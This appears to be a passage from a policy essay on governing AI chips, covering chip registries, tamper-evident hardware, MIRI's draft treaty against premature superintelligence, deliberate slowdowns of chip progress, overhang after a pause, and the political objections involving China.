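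These approaches work best together. An authority could register every data-centre chip it can find, add location checks to those that support them, and buy back the rest where they are cheap. Registration has to come first, because the authority needs it to know how large the other tasks are.

### What an international agreement would need

A treaty has to convince governments that distrust each other and each other's chipmakers. Ansari argues that "tamper-evident" chips, which show inspectors when someone has interfered with them, would be enough for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the same idea when it seals nuclear equipment. Making chips tamper-evident is more realistic than making them tamper-proof, but it works only if inspectors can visit the chips or at least get reliable signals from them.

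According to Aarne and Petrie, a system of flexHEGs would first require governments to agree on a design. They might start with a provisional standard based on existing technology, then either review commercial designs or create a new one jointly, with each side explaining its choices so that nobody could hide a weakness. Two blocs that could not cooperate might each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10%.

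Inspectors would then have to watch production. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factories, and independent laboratories would test every guarantee processor. They would also take a small random sample of finished devices and examine them in detail. If they sampled one device in a thousand and a manufacturer had compromised *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

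1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance of detecting at least one compromised device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and more than 99.99% if there are 10,000. The method is therefore likely to catch a large hidden programme but could easily miss a handful of altered chips. Since a single compromised device could be enough to leak a powerful model, Aarne and Petrie add other precautions, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that nobody can arrange to receive compromised ones.

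This stage would be easier if chip output stayed flat, because inspectors would have fewer new devices to check. But if more companies caught up and made advanced chips, inspectors would have more factories to cover, including Chinese ones that would have to admit foreign representatives.

The last requirement is a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie want it to include chips without flexHEGs, because a government could otherwise evade the agreement by using a stockpile of old chips. Negotiators would have to decide which chips are powerful enough to register. Aarne and Petrie think consumer GPUs could probably be exempt and the threshold would need to be revised regularly, though less often if chips improved slowly. National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared factories and clusters, as they do for nuclear programmes.

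Old chips are the hardest part of verification, and a 90% target would be far too lax. Completing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at typical efficiency, so 10,000 H100s could do it in a little under ten months. Those chips amount to about 0.04% of the computing power Nvidia is producing in 2026, and few registries of any kind are accurate to within 0.04%. An agreement that had to prevent every run of that size would therefore depend on intelligence work and on detecting large power loads, whatever verification features the chips had.

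Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power. They expect an agreement to succeed anyway, because the most powerful models, which they consider the most dangerous, need far more. That is easier to believe while the computing power needed for frontier models keeps growing beyond what any hidden stockpile could supply than if hardware and spending both stalled.

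Negotiators who expected a slowdown would therefore have reason to agree on how to handle existing chips before agreeing on an ideal design for new ones. Without needing new chips, each government could declare its stock, let others check random samples, and put its older chips in a limited number of monitored sites. Negotiators could then turn to the joint design, with more time to get it right.

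## Proposals to slow chip progress on purpose

Negotiators who want more time could try to slow chip progress deliberately. A few writers have proposed this, for reasons ranging from saving electricity to preventing human extinction. But a government-imposed slowdown would differ from a natural one, mainly because someone could secretly opt out of it.

### Factories as a point of control

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that governments could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories. He was considering how to delay whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a person's brain on a computer. Estimates of the computing power this needs ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, whereas AI designed from scratch might need far less if someone found clever algorithms. Slower hardware would therefore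 make designed AI more likely to come first. People who mainly fear designed AI can use his argument about chip factories only because such AI has also turned out to need a great deal of computing power.

Branwen counted fewer than 14 companies that do most of the world's chip manufacturing. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2017 TSMC expected to pay about $20 billion for its next one, so the price had doubled roughly every five years. Companies could not escape regulation by splitting production among small factories, because small-scale production costs too much, and the higher prices would slow progress anyway. A factory would also be hard to hide, since it needs tens of megawatts of power and huge clean rooms. Regulators could also restrict research, and manufacturers would then soon run out of ways to cut costs with existing methods.

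Branwen cites a 2010 accident as evidence that chip production is fragile. A voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory plant cut world flash memory output by an estimated 7.5%. The accident shows how much output depends on one plant, but companies can see regulation coming and lobby against it, which they can't do with a voltage dip.

Branwen said he could not make the case that slowing chips was desirable, and he thought China very unlikely to agree, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. An earlier writer, Berglas, had proposed a moratorium on faster computers but later decided that restricting hardware would not work. Branwen took some hope from the fact that far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than experts once expected. He noted that a new nuclear state only has to copy old designs, while a country that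 wanted to continue Moore's Law alone would have to keep beating the best chips in the world. But the main nuclear treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a limit on chip progress would bind the leaders most.

### A speed limit for chips

In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) proposes limiting how densely manufacturers pack transistors, to reduce energy use and costs and to let new companies into the industry. The proposal is guided by "computational sufficiency", the idea that society should have only as much computing as it needs and has the resources for. Burns does not say what the limit should be or who would enforce it, and expects the details to emerge from attempts at regulation.

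A density limit could work against Burns's first aim. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. Burns accepts that denser chips brought these gains, but suspects that engineers would have found other methods if they had aimed directly at saving energy.

Designers could also get around a limit on transistor density. Burns himself describes how they eased the heat problem of dense chips by adding cores and using GPUs. Nvidia's Rubin has 8.8 times the TPP of the H100 but only about 2.1 times the transistor density. If a 2022 rule had frozen density, and Rubin's performance had fallen in proportion to its number of transistors, it would still have had about four times the H100's TPP.

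### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that would run it.

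| Subject | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors' approval above 10²² |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ operations |
| Existing chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| New chips | Tracking from factory to installation, with a halt to production wherever tracking fails |
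| Number of new chips | No fixed limit, but the two leading countries may jointly cap yearly production |
| Performance per chip | No fixed limit, but officials may restrict the speed, precision and links of monitored chips |
| Hardware research | Restrictions on designing better AI chips and on improving how factories make them |
| Chipmaking machines | Transfers between members only if both leading countries approve |

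The draft therefore includes hardware research among its restricted subjects, but it would not automatically ban all of it. Officials would classify each activity as "controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "banned".

Scher and colleagues worry that more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide because they would use less electricity, and that new manufacturing methods could create a source of untracked chips. Cheaper chips would also undermine the cluster threshold of 16 H100s, which two Rubin chips already exceed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that much computing power. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the same amount would cost about $68,000 five years later, and inspectors would have to deal with far more owners.

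### Why a country might defect

A treaty that stops chip progress leaves improvements still to be found, and the first country to use them gets an advantage that grows with every year the others comply. A country has much less reason to try harder in secret when chips stop improving for physical reasons, because it would gain little.

Slower growth in computing power could make a treaty on AI more stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.7 months, because it has more computing power. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so monitoring has to be more intensive and costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring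 costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after 18.9 months of pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it instead grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth rate of chip sales, the same equations give an agreement that lasts about two and a half years. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate if price-performance stalled while spending kept growing, the agreement lasts nearly five years. If computing power stopped growing, catch-up would take about 15 months however long the pause had lasted. Gan used illustrative values for how much each country wants to win, so the durations mean little by themselves, but it is useful for negotiators to know that slower growth makes an agreement last longer. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A includes a five-year pause, would have good reason to want computing power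 to grow more slowly during that pause.

A limit on hardware would also take a long time to break. A country could secretly start a training run with chips it already has and finish within months, but a secret chip programme would take years to get from design to mass production. Mass production would also require a factory, which inspectors could watch.

The research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while the main hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in risky organisations. For hardware, they suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. But phone chips and AI chips share many manufacturing processes. Unless officials also restricted work on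 phone chip processes, a country could perfect a new one and have it ready for AI chips on the day it left the treaty.

Countries outside the treaty are a further problem. In a reply to critics, MIRI expects these countries' stocks of useful chips to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. But chips seem to wear out slowly, and a treaty that stops chips from improving also stops old ones from becoming obsolete. MIRI's better argument is that members would control the factories and machines outsiders need. It concedes that outsiders could continue hardware and algorithmic research, but thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage.

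### What happens when the limit ends

Critics of a pause in AI development fear a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities might leap almost overnight, and more so after a longer pause. A comment on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimates that after three years a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming a fourfold gain in each of three chip generations. At the measured growth rate of 49% a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much.

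The overhang comes from stopping training while chips accumulate, so limiting chips should reduce it. The table shows how much computing power the world would have after a three-year pause in training. It assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the pause and that chips are retired only in the last row.

| Chips during the pause | World computing power after three years |
|---|---|
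| No limit | 16 times today's |
| Price-performance stalls, spending keeps growing | 8 times |
| Yearly output stays at today's level | 4 times |
| New chips only replace retired ones | Unchanged |

If a limit on chips were lifted, the supply of AI chips would rise gradually because new factories take years to build, though factories already making advanced phone chips could switch to AI chips sooner.

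There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up suddenly after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, also from AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for trends that returned to their old path after an outside event interrupted them. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. In 1963 somebody put one in a car, and the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. The post suggests that catch-up is rare because governments tend to extend bans, investors and talented people leave, and demand for the key input falls. A long pause in AI training would similarly give chipmakers fewer reasons to develop better chips.

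Branwen found no catch-up in hard drives after the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit a quarter of the world's capacity to manufacture them. If prices had gone back to halving every year, a dollar would have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Mergers had meanwhile reduced the industry to three companies, which may explain part of the shortfall. None of these cases involved a product as valuable as advanced AI, so they are weak evidence about what laboratories would do with a large stock of idle chips.

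*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that resumes after a pause with more computing power. The laboratory passes through each later stage faster, so it spends less time exposed to that stage's dangers. In this model, an early pause lowers total risk even if nobody learns anything during it, while a late pause raises it. The result for early pauses could reverse if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

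### Capping each chip or capping the total

A cap on performance per chip would achieve little alone, because a rich developer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as developers can under export limits. Price-performance could also keep improving, since manufacturers could sell the permitted chips for less.

Companies and governments would also design around the cap, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. A comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes how countries responded to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The United States got better performance within the weight limit, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

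A cap on total output deals with clustering directly, but its effect depends on the unit. Manufacturers would respond to a cap on the number of chips by making each chip more powerful, and to a cap on total TPP by improving what TPP leaves out, such as memory. Scher and colleagues' draft does not specify a unit for its optional production cap, but its restrictions on hardware research would make either kind of cap harder to get around.

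Even a perfect output cap would leave the existing chips in place. Ten thousand H100s would be enough for a training run a hundred times larger than the draft allows, so inspectors would still need to monitor how owners use their chips. The cap is most useful for keeping the monitoring workload from growing.

### Costs and political objections

Branwen thought a slowdown would in effect put a minimum price on computing power. It would hurt makers of cheap devices and poorer countries most, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. Computing would also use more electricity. If governments had frozen efficiency at the level of Nvidia's A100, for example, doing the B200's work would take about three times as much power. Limits on manufacturing research could also hold back scientific computing and other uses that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

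Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks, which will persuade only readers who think the danger is about that large and that a treaty would reduce it. They would leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted. They answer the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more.

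The political objection is mostly about China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It also argues that AI should not be treated like weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. Scher and colleagues would count two of those inputs, computing power and factories, so the second objection is weaker against limits on chips than against limits on AI in general.

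The Center for American Progress reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The think tank thought it foolish not to test whether Beijing would negotiate. China would have its own reason to refuse a hardware freeze, because Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia for as long as the freeze lasted. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, countries that join would get access to the members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and those that refuse would face trade restrictions. These terms might attract small countries, but China would probably not accept permanent dependence on chips that Washington could withhold.

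Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that an alarming accident or a surge of public support could create it quickly, and proposes smaller steps in the meantime. The first is for the United States and China to each track AI hardware within their own borders and share limited information about it, while chip research continues as before.
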